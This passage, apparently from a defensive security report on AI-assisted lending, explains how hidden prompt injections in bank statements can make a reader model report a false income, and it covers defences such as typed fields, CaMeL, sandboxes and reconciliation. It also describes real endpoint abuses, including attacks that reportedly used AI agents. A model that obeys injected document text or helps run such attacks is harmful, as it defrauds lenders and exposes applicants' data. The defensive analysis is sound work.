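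The comparison doesn't depend on how someone hid the text, and it worked for every method Murray tried, including fonts that display every letter as a blank. It also allows invisible text that matches the page, such as the computer-readable words laid over the image in a searchable scan. A rule against all invisible text would reject many legitimate scans.

The detection tool PhantomLint found the hidden prompts in all 113 real documents known to contain them, including 65 CVs. It gave three false alarms on 3,257 research papers, or about 0.09%. At that rate, a lender with 50,000 applications a year would get about 46 false alarms. The tool doesn't alter the documents, so its main drawback is the delay, which averaged 68 seconds per paper on a 2021 laptop.

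The perfect detection rate is less impressive than it looks, because Murray found most of the documents by searching the web for common injection phrases, and the tool looks for similar phrases. A hidden row with a false salary would contain no such phrase, so the tool would not compare it with the page. A lender should compare at least every amount with the page, even if the surrounding text looks harmless. This would probably cause more false alarms, since OCR sometimes misreads digits.

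Alternatively, the lender could discard the text layer and give the model only the OCR text. This would keep most hidden text from the model, but visible text, including payment references and forged reports, would still reach it.

### A reader that can only fill in fields

The other group of defences is designed for a model that will sometimes follow the hidden text. In the earlier example, the applicant to the first two-input lender has average income and a debt of x2 = 1 but declares an income of x1 = 1. If the average income is $4,000 a month and one standard deviation is $2,000, the applicant is claiming to earn $6,000. Hidden text in the bank statement supports that figure and includes an instruction to approve the loan.

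The lender can give the document to a reader model that has no tools, so it can't send messages, search a database or open another file. The model can return only a few typed fields: a monthly income between 0 and 50,000, a currency from a fixed list, and a yes or no for whether the name matches the application. Ordinary code rejects anything else. The request to approve the loan has no effect, because there is no field for a recommendation.

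*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that allows four types of field: whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values, and choices from a set that the developer has written in advance. None of these can hold a sentence written by an attacker. The defence also limits the length of lists, since a long series of numbers could encode a message.

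In their three test systems, for shopping, scheduling and fixing software bugs, this reduced attack success to zero. But they exclude attacks that only supply false information, which is what a dishonest borrower would most likely try. Their shopping assistant has the same weakness. It reduces each product review to two numbers, one of which is how strongly the reviewer recommends the product. An injected review can't make the assistant buy something else by giving it an order, but it can still produce a false recommendation score of 10 out of 10.

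Ordinary code then puts the checked fields into the formula and calculates the score. Each input should have one permitted source. In this example, income can come from the reader, but debt comes only from the credit bureau. The same rule would stop the false credit score in PIBench, because the reader would have no field for a credit score and the code would take it directly from the bureau's data.

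This design may leave out useful details that don't fit into any field. For example, a statement might show that an applicant has just returned from parental leave. The lender could add a field for that, or let the reader write a note that only a human underwriter sees, but the note could still mislead the underwriter.

### A planner that never sees the document

Some systems also use a language model to decide what happens next, such as whether to request another document. This planner often has powerful tools, so injected text should never reach it. In the programmer Simon Willison's dual-model pattern, the planner can use tools but receives only trusted instructions, and a separate model without tools processes the untrusted text.

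The planner can have the reader summarise the statement and save the result under a name such as SUMMARY, then have the software show SUMMARY to the underwriter. The planner can do this without receiving the text, but it can't make a decision that depends on the contents. Jacob and colleagues' typed fields allow such decisions when they depend on simple facts. For instance, if a field shows that the name doesn't match, the planner can request proof of identity.

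CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, adds rules about where data may go. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that the planner writes the whole plan from the trusted request before the system reads any untrusted data. A separate program then carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks the rules before every tool call.

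For a loan application, the plan might be to read the income from the statement, get the debt from the bureau, calculate the score and email the result to the applicant. The lender could require the email address to come from the verified customer record. If hidden text in the statement gives a different address, the program detects where that address came from and blocks the email. But a false income in the statement would still affect the score, because the plan allows the statement's income to be used in the calculation.

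CaMeL blocked nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* says it performs ordinary tasks about as well as an unprotected system. Wang and colleagues, however, argue that such systems lose much of their usefulness when the next step has to depend on a document's contents. I expect this limitation to matter less in lending, where most applications go through the same steps in the same order.

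### Giving each part only the access it needs

The same designs apply the broader security principle of least privilege, which gives each part of a system only the access its job requires. Tool Filter is a simple version for assistants. The model chooses the tools it needs before it sees any untrusted data. For example, an assistant asked to summarise emails would keep the tool for reading them but not the one for sending them.

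In Wang and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, Tool Filter cut a strong attack's success rate from 42.2% to 6.9%. The assistant's completion rate on ordinary tasks also fell, from 81.4% to 68.0%, probably because it sometimes lost access to a tool it later needed. This drop can be much larger on complicated tasks. In CAD's comparison on AgentDyn, an assistant completed 46.7% of ordinary tasks without restrictions but only 6.7% when restricted by Progent.

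These are general assistants that must determine what access each new task requires. A lender's document reader always does the same job and never needs a tool, so the lender can remove all the reader's tools in advance with almost no loss of function.

Restricting tools can't stop an attacker from misusing the ones that remain. An assistant that pays invoices needs the payment tool, and an attacker can try to change the recipient. The lender or bank then needs a further rule, such as allowing payments only to recipients the customer has already confirmed.

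### What a sandbox does

A sandbox is an environment that limits what the code inside it can reach. In a loan system, the document parser and any code that a language model writes during the process belong in a sandbox. The parser opens the uploaded file and extracts its text and page images. Parsers are complicated, and a specially made file can sometimes exploit a bug in one to run the attacker's code. The model may write code such as a short script to add up deposits, and if it has read injected text, the attacker may have influenced that code.

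The sandbox should deny three things:

- **The network**, so that the code can't send data out or download more of the attacker's software.
- **Credentials**, such as the passwords and keys for the credit bureau and the lender's database.
- **Other applicants' files**, which means giving each application its own sandbox and deleting it afterwards.

Limits on time and memory also help, because they stop one malicious file from tying up the server. If the language model runs on an outside company's computers, a program outside the sandbox has to send it the text, since the parser has no network access. The whole system might then look like this:

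| Part | What it receives | What it may return |
|---|---|---|
| Document parser, in a sandbox | One applicant's file | Text and page images |
| Reader model, with no tools | That text | Typed fields |
| Model-written code, in a sandbox | A list of transactions | A number |
| Planner | Typed fields that have passed the checks | A next step from a fixed list |
| Scoring code | Checked fields and bureau data | A score |

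Every exception to a sandbox's restrictions weakens it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a system that permits outgoing email, where injected text can cause the system to send sensitive data in a message that looks ordinary. A sandbox that only checks whether email is allowed would let the message through, but CaMeL's rules could block it because of where the data came from.

### A false income in the right field

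Suppose the lender has done all this correctly. The parser opens the applicant's statement in its sandbox and extracts the text, including the hidden part. The reader model follows the hidden text and returns a monthly income of 6,000, which is a valid number within the permitted range.

The scoring code converts $6,000 to x1 = 1, gets a score just above 0.75 and approves the loan. With the true income of $4,000, the score would have been 0.62. No code has broken out of the sandbox or tried to use the network, read a password or open another file. The false figure left through the one field meant for income.

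Tightening the range to 0–10,000 would rule out absurd incomes but still allow $6,000. Comparing the figure with the application form wouldn't help either, because the applicant declared the same amount there. The deposits listed in the PDF are also weak evidence, because the applicant could have edited them.

The lender should instead compare the income with transactions that it gets directly from the applicant's bank, with the applicant's permission. This check is called reconciliation, and ordinary code can do it:

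1. The code selects the regular salary deposits from the last three months, which are $4,000 each.
2. It compares their average with the extracted income of $6,000.
3. The extracted figure is 50% higher than the average, well above a permitted difference of 5%, so the code stops the application and sends it to an employee.

The employee needs to see the mismatch before the system makes an offer. Applicants who are paid in cash, have several accounts or have just changed jobs may fail the check even if they told the truth, so a mismatch should lead to a question rather than an automatic refusal.

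The check also limits how much an undetected lie can raise the score. If it permits a 5% difference, the applicant could claim at most $4,200, which raises the score from 0.62 to about 0.64. Among people with average income, only those with a true score between about 0.74 and 0.75 could be approved this way. This limit holds however well the hidden text works on the model.

A lender with a reliable bank connection could calculate income from the bank data and use the uploaded statement only to look for discrepancies. Payment references in that data would still contain text written by outsiders, so the code should rely on the amounts, dates and verified payers rather than have a language model interpret the references.

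Reconciliation can't catch a false claim that the comparison data also supports. If a friend sends the applicant $2,000 every month to pass as salary, the bank will correctly report those deposits. This is ordinary income fraud, and it would work just as well in a system without a language model. The lender could check whether the deposits come from a known employer, or ask the employer to confirm the salary.

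### When a person should approve

A person should first approve any action that could cause serious harm, such as paying out a large loan, changing the account that receives the money, or accepting an application that failed reconciliation. Bicakci's grant system is stricter because a human panel makes every final decision and the model only provides scores and comments.

Approval protects the lender only if the person sees more than the model's summary. An underwriter should see the page image, the figure the reader extracted and the bank's total side by side. In the example, the page and the bank's total would both show $4,000, so the false figure would be obvious.

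Reviewers also have limited time. If each review took ten minutes, checking 50,000 applications a year would take more than 8,300 hours, and reviewers would probably start to approve files without reading them properly. If reconciliation flagged 2% of the applications, checking only those would take about 170 hours.

Each approval should apply to a single action, with a fixed amount and recipient. If an employee approves a $10,000 payment to one account and injected text later changes the account number, the payment software should reject the transfer and ask for a new approval.

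## How are scoring endpoints abused without attacking the model?

Attackers can use an endpoint to obtain personal data, test stolen cards or run up a lender's bills without copying the model or causing it to miscalculate a score. In the best-documented cases, they wanted information about other people and got it through features that firms had built for customers or loan agents.

### Looking up another person's credit score

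In 2021, Bill Demirkapi, a university student and security researcher, was shopping for a student loan when he found a lender's page that offered to check his eligibility from his name, address and date of birth. He read the page's code, which, according to KrebsOnSecurity, called an Experian API that supplies lenders with FICO scores, a common type of US credit score. Visitors can read any code that runs in their own browser, so the API's address was effectively public.

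Demirkapi could query the API directly because it didn't require a password or key. It also accepted a date of birth of all zeros, so a name and mailing address were enough to get the score of any of tens of millions of Americans. He wrote a small program to automate the lookups. KrebsOnSecurity tried it on a friend, with the friend's permission, and it returned the correct score.

The API also returned up to four risk factors that help explain why a score isn't higher. For the friend, whose score was in the mid-700s, these included high balances relative to credit limits and too many accounts with consumer finance companies. A declined applicant gets similar reasons by law, but here a stranger could get them too. A criminal with a list of stolen identities could use the scores to choose the identities most likely to get a loan. The risk factors could also make a phishing message more convincing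 by letting the sender mention the victim's real debts.

It is unclear how many other lenders had the same weakness. Demirkapi suspected that hundreds or thousands of companies used the API and that many of them exposed it in the same way. He refused to tell Experian which lender he had found because he expected the company to fix that one case and leave the rest. Experian identified the lender anyway and had the access disabled. It said that it had confirmed only this one instance and that none of its own systems had been compromised. KrebsOnSecurity doesn't report any criminal use of the page, so the case proves that the lookup was possible but doesn't show that it harmed anyone. People who had frozen their credit files were safe from lookups through this particular API.

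A password would have stopped Demirkapi, but it wouldn't stop someone who obtains an account under false pretences. In 2013, KrebsOnSecurity reported that an identity-theft service was automatically pulling credit data from an Experian subsidiary. The man who ran the service had told the subsidiary he was a private investigator.

### Insurance quotes that fill themselves in

Some car insurers shorten their online quote forms by filling in part of them with information bought from data brokers. The customer enters a few details, such as a full name and date of birth, and the insurer adds the rest, including the driver's licence number and similar details about other drivers in the household.

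This saves an honest customer from finding their licence, but someone who enters another person's name and date of birth gets that person's licence number. The thief doesn't need the price that the insurer's model then calculates, which may be perfectly accurate.

InsuranceNewsNet's *ATTORNEY GENERAL JAMES SECURES $14.2 MILLION FROM CAR INSURANCE COMPANIES* (2025), a republished press release from the New York attorney general's office, describes a hacking campaign against these tools. Attacks on eight insurers exposed the data of more than 825,000 New Yorkers. The hackers used some of the licence numbers to file false unemployment claims during the COVID-19 pandemic. KrebsOnSecurity noted that many states required a licence number to prove identity for those benefits when another insurer, Geico, disclosed a similar theft in 2021.

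| Insurer | New Yorkers exposed (approx.) | Penalty to attorney general | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity | 245,000 | $2 million | Three attacks; 180,000 of the records came from password-protected tools for agents |
| American Family and Midvale | 200,000 | $2.8 million | Most records became exposed by mistake after a change of security systems |
| State Auto | Over 100,000 | $2 million | Nothing in place to detect excessive requests from one user |
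| Metromile | 90,000 | $2 million | One attack, unnoticed for two months |
| Hagerty | 66,000 | $1.3 million | Staff saw unusual activity but didn't immediately recognise it as an attack on personal data |
| Liberty Mutual | 50,000 | $2 million | Attacks on three quote tools that had never had a privacy assessment |
| Farmers | 45,000 | $1.3 million | Three attacks; after the first, Farmers missed similar flaws in other tools |
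| The Hartford | 30,000 | $815,000 | Two attacks; security policies existed but didn't work in practice |

One warning sign is a jump in abandoned quotes, because a thief who has seen the licence number on the form has no reason to buy a policy. Honest customers also often abandon quotes because they are comparing prices. Suppose 1,000 people a day normally start a quote with an insurer and 600 of them leave without buying. If a thief adds 5,000 requests, the share of abandoned quotes rises from 60% to 93%, which is easy to notice. But a thief who sent only 20 requests a day would raise the share to just under 61%, which an insurer would probably take for normal variation.

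Infinity's case shows that the risk extends to the password-protected quote tools insurers gave agents, which filled in data in the same way as the public forms. Infinity didn't require a second proof of identity at login, so a stolen agent password could be enough to get in.

On 14 October 2025, the attorney general announced settlements worth $14.2 million, and New York's Department of Financial Services announced penalties of more than $19 million over the same breaches. These sums are probably separate, because the attorney general's figure is the sum of the penalties in the table, and Bloomberg Law's *NY Fines Auto Insurance Companies $19 Million Over Data Breaches* (2025) reports that the department secured the $19 million, naming the same eight companies. If so, the total is more than $33 million, or about $40 for each person exposed.

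*New York secures over $19 million in settlements from auto insurers* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, instead presents the $19 million as the total announced by both agencies and puts each insurer's penalty between $1.85 million and $3 million. The Hartford's $815,000 is below that range, so it can't be the whole penalty Orrick describes, but it could be part of that penalty or an addition to it. Bloomberg Law's account seems more reliable on this point because it reports the department's own statement.

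### The loan agents' service at Shinhan Bank

In late September and early October 2026, a series of attacks hit South Korean financial firms. Shinhan Bank lost data on about 25,000 customers through a service that loan agents use to track applications. These agents are outsiders who bring borrowers to the bank, much like the comparison sites and brokers that use lenders' APIs in the United States.

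*대출모집인 전용 서비스 ‘보안 구멍’…신한은행 정보유출 원인* (2026), an article in 헤럴드경제 미주판, the US edition of a Korean business newspaper, gives the most detailed description of the method. It relies on financial industry sources, so the official investigation may correct some details. The attacker reportedly studied how the service communicated with the bank and bypassed its identity check, then repeatedly submitted random values for customer numbers and other lookup fields. The service returned the records that matched, and these led to further data, including phone numbers, annual incomes and the borrowing limits the bank had calculated. The leak also included 66 resident registration numbers, Korea's national identity numbers.

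Two protections seem to have failed: authentication, which establishes who is making a request, and authorisation, which determines which records that person may see. The attacker got past authentication, but even a properly logged-in loan agent should have been able to see only the customers they had brought to the bank. If the service had applied this rule to every lookup, random customer numbers would have returned nothing.

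The borrowing limits were outputs of the bank's lending system, so the attacker obtained thousands of results, along with the applicants' incomes, without submitting a loan application. In principle, pairs of incomes and limits could help someone copy the model, although the attacker seems to have wanted the personal data.

The number of guesses an attacker needs depends on how many of the possible numbers belong to customers. Finding 25,000 customers takes about 50,000 requests if half of the numbers belong to customers, but 25 million if only one in 1,000 does, which even a basic monitor should notice. The public reports don't include the number of requests Shinhan received.

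Other firms soon reported breaches. Data on 119 customers leaked from a mobile system for KB Kookmin Bank's employees, and data on 89 customers leaked from Hana Bank's sales support system (Lee, 2026, *Shinhan, Kookmin, Hana data breaches fuel concerns over AI-powered cyberattacks*). By 14 October, breaches at 16 firms had exposed about 100,000 personal records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). Regulators had found no evidence that account or card numbers had leaked.

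Shinhan and Yegaram Savings Bank account for roughly two thirds of the exposed records, based on the figure of 40,000 people for Yegaram in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026). Most of the 16 firms' breaches have no detailed public explanation, so we can't assume that all of them involved a lending service or the same flaw as Shinhan's.

The regulators' wider inspection suggests that weaknesses like Shinhan's are common. They had checked 555 financial firms by 8 October and found security deficiencies at 130. Park lists gaps in authentication and authorisation for external systems among the frequent problems, along with missing software updates and a lack of round-the-clock monitoring.

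### How much did AI agents do?

The attacker used AI tools in this campaign, but it is still uncertain how much of the work the tools did. The strongest evidence comes from CrowdStrike, a US security firm, which linked the attacks it studied to a single internet address. Coker reports that the server at that address was running ARTEX, an open-source program that uses AI agents to find and test security weaknesses. It also held Chinese-language instructions for a language model on how to carry out such tests. A second server, in Hong Kong, contained histories of the attacker's sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

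The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) adds that the compromised systems included one bank's loan inquiry service for brokers and another's mobile system for employees. These descriptions match Shinhan and KB Kookmin. The attacker mainly used the Chinese model DeepSeek v4.1-flash and asked Claude where to sell stolen Korean data. CrowdStrike concludes with moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money, but has not linked the activity to a known group.

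The AI may have discovered the flaw at Shinhan, or the attacker may have found it and used AI only to exploit it faster. Once someone knows the flaw, a short conventional script can repeat the request with different customer numbers. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike nevertheless thinks the AI made a large difference. In an interview reported by 박 and 윤 (2026), in *아마추어 해커에게 시중은행들이 털린 이유…AI가 바꾼 해킹 경제학*, he says the attacker was so unskilled that he doubts they could have carried out the attacks alone. The attacker had left records of the attacks on a server where outsiders could read them. Meyers saw familiar techniques used faster and on a larger scale, but no new ones.

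Accounts of the method also conflict. Lee's early report says that the server found in the Shinhan investigation may have been used for credential stuffing, in which an attacker tries stolen usernames and passwords on many services. In the other account, the attacker avoided the identity check and guessed customer numbers. The attacker might have used both methods on different systems, but the distinction matters to a bank because better passwords wouldn't prevent someone from guessing customer numbers and avoiding the identity check.

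It is also unclear whether one person or group attacked all 16 firms. CrowdStrike traced its cases to one address, but Smalley (2026) reports in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* that the authorities had found 33 addresses by 6 October. One attacker can easily use 33 addresses, so the number of addresses doesn't settle the question. South Korea's president said that signs of AI agents had emerged in at least some of the attacks, a more careful claim than many headlines made.

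The police opened a formal case with 28 investigators (임, 2026, *경찰, 금융권 해킹 정식 수사…4개팀·28명 전담팀 투입*). The authorities were still trying to identify the perpetrators on 19 October, when the heads of five large banks had to answer questions in parliament (Lee, 2026, *CEOs of major banks grilled at Assembly audit over AI cyberattacks*).

Whatever the AI's exact role, a service is probably no longer safe just because few people know about it. Experts quoted in The Korea Herald's *Some 25,000 customers' info leaked from Shinhan Bank* (2026) thought the attacker had looked for weak online services at random rather than targeting Shinhan. With a program that can examine many firms at once, an attacker can find a forgotten page for loan agents without knowing in advance which firm has one.

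### Using the answer to test stolen cards

Some attackers want only a yes-or-no answer. In card enumeration, a criminal submits many variants of a card's details through a merchant's checkout, which sends each attempt to the bank that issued the card. The bank authorises or declines each payment, and the criminal uses the responses to find out which details are correct. The amounts can be tiny because the purchases are only tests. The criminal can then use the confirmed details for a larger purchase or sell them.

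Suppose a criminal has a valid card number but doesn't know the expiry date or the three-digit security code. If the card expires within the next five years, there are 60 possible months and 1,000 possible codes, or 60,000 combinations. If the endpoint returns only "declined", the criminal may have to search through all of them. But if the response shows which detail was wrong, the criminal can find the month first and then the code, in at most 1,060 attempts. A refusal for insufficient funds is also useful, because it suggests that the card details are correct and that the criminal should try again after payday.

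An honest customer who mistypes the code also wants to know which detail to correct. Reason codes create a similar conflict for lenders.

The fraud model may make no obvious mistake during such an attack. It might give a $1 payment a low score because so little money is at stake, which could be reasonable for that payment alone. The attack shows up in the pattern across payments, such as hundreds with nearly identical card details. Criminals can hide the pattern by spreading the attempts over many merchants so that each sees only a few. The issuing bank or the card network can then see much more of the attack than any single merchant.

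It is hard to tell from totals whether defences against enumeration are working. Suppose a card network blocks 10% more attacks than a year earlier, while losses from enumeration fall by 15%. Those changes are consistent with better defences, but they don't show how many attempts still succeed. The network may have blocked more attacks because criminals launched more, and losses depend partly on what criminals do with the cards they have confirmed.

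Criminals can test stolen identities on a loan endpoint in a similar way. If a lender returns "identity not found" for some applications and "declined" for others, the second answer suggests that the name, date of birth and identity number belong together. The criminal can then use that identity elsewhere, even though the lender correctly refused the loan.

### Using up capacity and money

An attacker can also cause harm without learning anything from the responses. The simplest way is to send more requests than the service can handle. Suppose a lender can process 200 applications at a time and each takes four seconds, mostly spent waiting for outside vendors. The lender can then handle 50 applications a second. If honest applicants send ten a second and an attacker sends 60, the lender has to turn away 20 of the 70. If it can't tell honest applications from the attacker's, about 29% of honest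 applicants get no answer. A slow response can be nearly as bad as none for a lender on a comparison site, where competing offers often arrive within two seconds.

Fake applications can also cost money, because lenders may pay outside companies for identity lookups and credit reports. Consider a lender that receives 20,000 fake applications in a weekend. The prices and proportions here are assumptions chosen for illustration:

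- Each identity lookup costs $0.50, and the lender runs one for every application.
- A quarter of the applications use stolen identities and pass the lookup. The lender buys a credit report for each of these, at $2.
- A language model then reads an uploaded bank statement for the same 5,000 applications, at $2 per million tokens. An ordinary statement has 6,000 tokens, but the attacker uploads statements with 400,000.

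| Step | Applications | Cost per application | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity lookup | 20,000 | $0.50 | $10,000 |
| Credit report | 5,000 | $2.00 | $10,000 |
| Reading a long statement | 5,000 | $0.80 | $4,000 |
| Calculating the score | 5,000 | Less than $0.0001 | Less than $1 |

The weekend costs the lender about $24,000, including less than a dollar for the scoring model. The language model would have cost only $60 if the statements had been ordinary. If the lender reads each statement as soon as the applicant uploads it, before the identity lookup, the language model processes all 20,000 files and its cost rises to $16,000.

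Even without stolen identities, the attacker would cost the lender $10,000 in lookups. That is a nuisance for a large bank but could be serious for a small lender, particularly one that has prepaid for a limited number of lookups. Once the fake applications use these up, honest applicants have to wait until the lender buys more.

An attack with another aim can also run up the victim's bill. The car insurers bought the data for their quote forms from brokers, so the thieves may have made the insurers pay for the stolen records. At an assumed 10 cents per record, the data on 825,000 New Yorkers would have cost $82,500, much less than the later penalties.

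Long inputs are the newest of these problems, because a traditional scoring model does the same small calculation for every applicant. A language model has to process every token, and providers usually charge for each one, often at a higher rate for output. A document that makes the model write or reason at length therefore raises the bill further. The attacker can hide the extra text in the same way as an injection, so a statement of 400,000 tokens can look like an ordinary three-page PDF to an employee who opens it.

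## What do rate limits and access controls achieve?

A rate limit caps how many queries an endpoint accepts from one source in a given time. It slows an attacker who needs many queries and has few accounts, but it has little effect on attacks that need only a few queries or can be spread across hundreds of accounts. It also doesn't stop an endpoint from returning records that callers have no right to see.

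### How a token bucket works

The usual method of rate limiting is the token bucket. Each account has a counter, the bucket, which holds a limited number of permits called tokens (unrelated to the tokens a language model reads). Each query uses one token, and the system adds new ones at a steady rate until the bucket is full. If the bucket is empty, the endpoint rejects the query or makes the caller wait.

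Suppose a lender's bucket holds five permits and gains five a day, or one every 4.8 hours. An applicant with a full bucket can send five queries at once, perhaps to compare loan amounts, but then has to wait 4.8 hours for the next one. In t days, an account can send at most

B + r·t

queries, where B is the size of the bucket and r is the number of permits it gains each day. Here that means ten queries on the first day and five on each later day. The bucket's size sets how large a burst the lender tolerates, while the refill rate sets the long-run total.

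### How long a copy takes

An attack that needs Q queries takes Q/5 days from one account at five queries a day, ignoring the first burst. The query counts below come from the copying experiments described earlier.

| What the attacker copies | Queries | Time with one account | Accounts needed to finish in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with 20 inputs, exact scores | 21 | 5 days | 5 |
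| Logistic regression, labels only | 827 | 166 days | 166 |
| Decision tree with 26 leaves | 1,150 | 230 days | 230 |
| Logistic regression with banded inputs | 1,485 | 297 days | 297 |
| Larger model, by training a surrogate | 9,600 | Over 5 years | 1,920 |

The cap makes it impractical to train a surrogate model from a single account, but an attacker can still extract a simple logistic regression within a week. Lowering the cap to one query a day would only extend that to three weeks, and any applicant who mistyped an income would have to wait until the next day to correct it.

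An attacker with many accounts may not need the full day. New accounts often start with a full bucket of permits, so 230 of them could send all 1,150 queries in about 40 minutes if each answer takes two seconds. A lender can prevent this by starting new accounts with one permit.

The 21-query calculation is for an attacker who can set all 20 inputs. Suppose the applicant controls only five of them and the credit bureau supplies the other 15. One person can find the weights on the first five with six queries. The attacker then needs one query from each of 15 more people to separate the remaining weights. The total is still 21 queries, but the attacker now needs 16 people whose bureau records they know exactly. For a model like this, finding those people is a much bigger obstacle than the cap.

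### What the limit should count

A lender can count queries by account, IP address, device, applicant or the person being looked up. The last two are the same person when someone applies honestly for a loan, but they differ when a thief enters somebody else's name on an insurer's quote form.

| Queries counted per | Attack it slows | How an attacker gets around it |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Bulk copying by one partner | Opens more accounts |
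| Internet address | A simple script on one machine | Rents more addresses |
| Device | One person with many accounts | Uses or imitates more devices |
| Verified applicant | Copying through fake applicants | Recruits people or steals identities |
| Person looked up | Trying many incomes for one borrower | Looks up someone new each time |

An applicant who wants to find the lowest income that gets a loan needs about a dozen applications. A limit of three a month per person stretches this to four months. The limit has to cover all the lender's channels combined, or the same person can start again through a broker or a comparison site.

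The same limit does almost nothing against data theft, because someone who steals 100,000 driver's licence numbers may look up each victim only once. The lender or insurer should instead count how many different people are looked up from each account, device or address, since an honest driver asks about one household.

To limit card testing, a bank has to count wrong security codes both on each card and across all cards at each merchant. If it locks a card after five wrong codes, a criminal who has every detail except the three-digit code has a 0.5% chance of finding it. But a criminal with 1,000 such cards can expect to find about five codes without exceeding the limit on any card.

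In February 2021, New York's Department of Financial Services warned insurers that criminals were stealing data through instant-quote websites. According to the law firm Hunton, the department advised insurers to block suspicious addresses and consider limiting the number of quotes per user session. A session limit is weak protection by itself, because a script can usually start a new session for every quote.

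### Queries spread over many accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, spread their queries to Claude over about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Claude is a language model, not a scoring model. The companies had more than 16 million exchanges with it, and Anthropic says they used the answers to train their own models.

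That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, or seven or eight a day if spread evenly over 90 days, which is ordinary use of a chatbot. Any cap low enough to stop such an account would also have been too low for honest customers.

Use varied widely around that average. Moonshot had more than 3.4 million exchanges through what Anthropic calls hundreds of accounts, so its accounts must have averaged at least 3,400 each. A cap of 1,000 exchanges per account would have forced Moonshot to open several times as many accounts. That may not have been difficult, because the companies used commercial services that resell access to Claude. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them.

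This account of the campaigns comes from Anthropic, which uses it to argue for export controls on AI chips. The figures still matter to lenders, because a scoring model takes far fewer queries to copy than a chatbot. At 670 queries per account, copying the 26-leaf tree would take two accounts, and training a surrogate on 9,600 answers would take 15. But a lender can check a new partner much more thoroughly than an AI company can check a new chatbot user, so it would be hard to pose as even 15 comparison sites.

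### Checks across accounts

A velocity check counts how often the same detail appears across accounts within a period. If 230 accounts each send five queries, none exceeds its cap. But if all of them use the same 12 devices, the lender sees about 19 accounts per device, far more than one family would have. Other details worth counting include phone numbers and the bank accounts that would receive the loans.

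Anthropic relied on similar clues. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, and their traffic followed identical patterns with coordinated timing.

A velocity check can also compare one person's applications. Declared incomes of $40,000, $60,000, $50,000 and $55,000 within a week look like a search for the cut-off, although each application would seem normal on its own.

Activity totals for the whole service can reveal an attack that isn't visible in any single account. Insurers first noticed the quote-form thefts when abandoned quotes jumped, according to *NY Department of Financial Services Issues Cyber Fraud Alert to Auto Insurers* (Truță, 2021).

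All these checks depend on the attacker reusing something across accounts. An attacker who uses a separate device, address and phone number for each account leaves the checks little to count, but has to pay for all of them.

### Checking identity before returning a score

A lender can make each new account harder to create by verifying the applicant's identity before it returns a score or an offer. For example, it can send a code to a phone number that a bureau or phone company already has on file for the applicant, since a code sent to a number typed into the form proves only that the applicant has a phone.

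The order of the checks also affects the bill. In the earlier example, 20,000 fake applications cost a lender $10,000 in identity lookups at 50 cents each. If the lender first sends each applicant a code that costs one cent, and only 1,000 of the fake applications pass that check, it pays $200 for codes and $500 for lookups.

Attackers look for the accounts with the weakest checks. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because people most often exploited these routes to set up fraudulent accounts. At a lender, the weak point might be a test account for new partners or an old portal for brokers.

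Verification can't stop a competitor that pays real people to apply, because they pass the checks legitimately. But it limits the competitor to the number of people it can recruit, and the lender learns each person's name.

### Limiting the cost of each request

Limiting the number of queries is a poor way to control costs when some queries cost far more than others. The fake bank statements in the earlier example contained 400,000 tokens each, compared with 6,000 in an ordinary statement. If the lender rejects anything above 20,000 tokens before the model reads it, 5,000 statements cost at most $200 instead of $4,000. The lender should also limit the length of the model's output.

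A lender can also make expensive requests use more permits. If one permit represents one cent, a 50-cent identity lookup uses 50 permits and a $2 credit report uses 200.

A cap on total spending protects the lender's budget, but an attacker can use it to shut the service down. If the lender stops buying credit reports after $1,000 a day, 500 fake applications are enough to block everyone else until midnight. Reserving part of the budget for applicants who have already passed the identity check would reduce this problem.

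### What a cap cannot repair

Rate limits cannot make it safe to show one customer's record to another. An account limited to 100 lookups a day can still collect 36,500 records in a year, and someone who wants to know a particular person's debts needs only one lookup.

The fix is record-level authorisation, where the server checks on every request whether the caller may see that record. In a service for loan agents like the one attackers used at Shinhan Bank, the server should take the agent's identity from the login, because the caller can change anything in the request itself. It should then search only the customers that this agent brought to the bank.

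If agent 17 asks for customer 5012, who came through agent 40, the server should reply "not found", just as it would for a customer number that doesn't exist. The agent could infer from "access denied" that customer 5012 exists.

A public quote form has no login, so the server cannot check whether a visitor is allowed to see a record, and it should not send sensitive values at all. An insurer can look up a driver's licence number and use it to calculate the price while keeping the number on its own server.

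Masking part of a licence number on the page does not protect it if the browser still receives the full number. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2021) explains that the quote sites displayed only redacted licence numbers, but the thieves obtained the full ones. Orrick's *NYDFS updates cybersecurity fraud alert* (2021) reports that some of them used web-debugging tools, which show the data that passes between a website and the browser.

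In a follow-up alert in March 2021, New York told firms to stop filling in even redacted data, especially on public sites. According to the consultancy Treliant, the alert also described criminals who bought policies with stolen card details or electronic cheques to see the policyholder's data, and others who phoned insurance agents and tricked them into revealing it. Sensitive values therefore need protection after a policy is sold as well as before.

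### Logs that allow an attack to be reconstructed

After an attack, a lender has to work out whose data left and which decisions it can still trust. For each query, the log should record:

- the time, account, internet address and device
- the person looked up and the inputs submitted
- the fields returned and the version of the model that answered
- any limit or check that the query triggered

It is easy to forget to log which fields each response returned. Suppose a thief made 25,000 lookups, but only 3,000 responses included a licence number. If the log doesn't show which ones, the insurer has to treat all 25,000 people as victims. The inputs matter more when a partner is suspected of copying the model, because they show whether the partner sent data on real applicants or systematic variations of one record.

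Such a log contains a lot of personal data, so it can become a target too. The lender can replace names and identity numbers with codes that only a separate, well-protected system can reverse. The lender should also keep the log where someone who breaks into the endpoint can't alter it.

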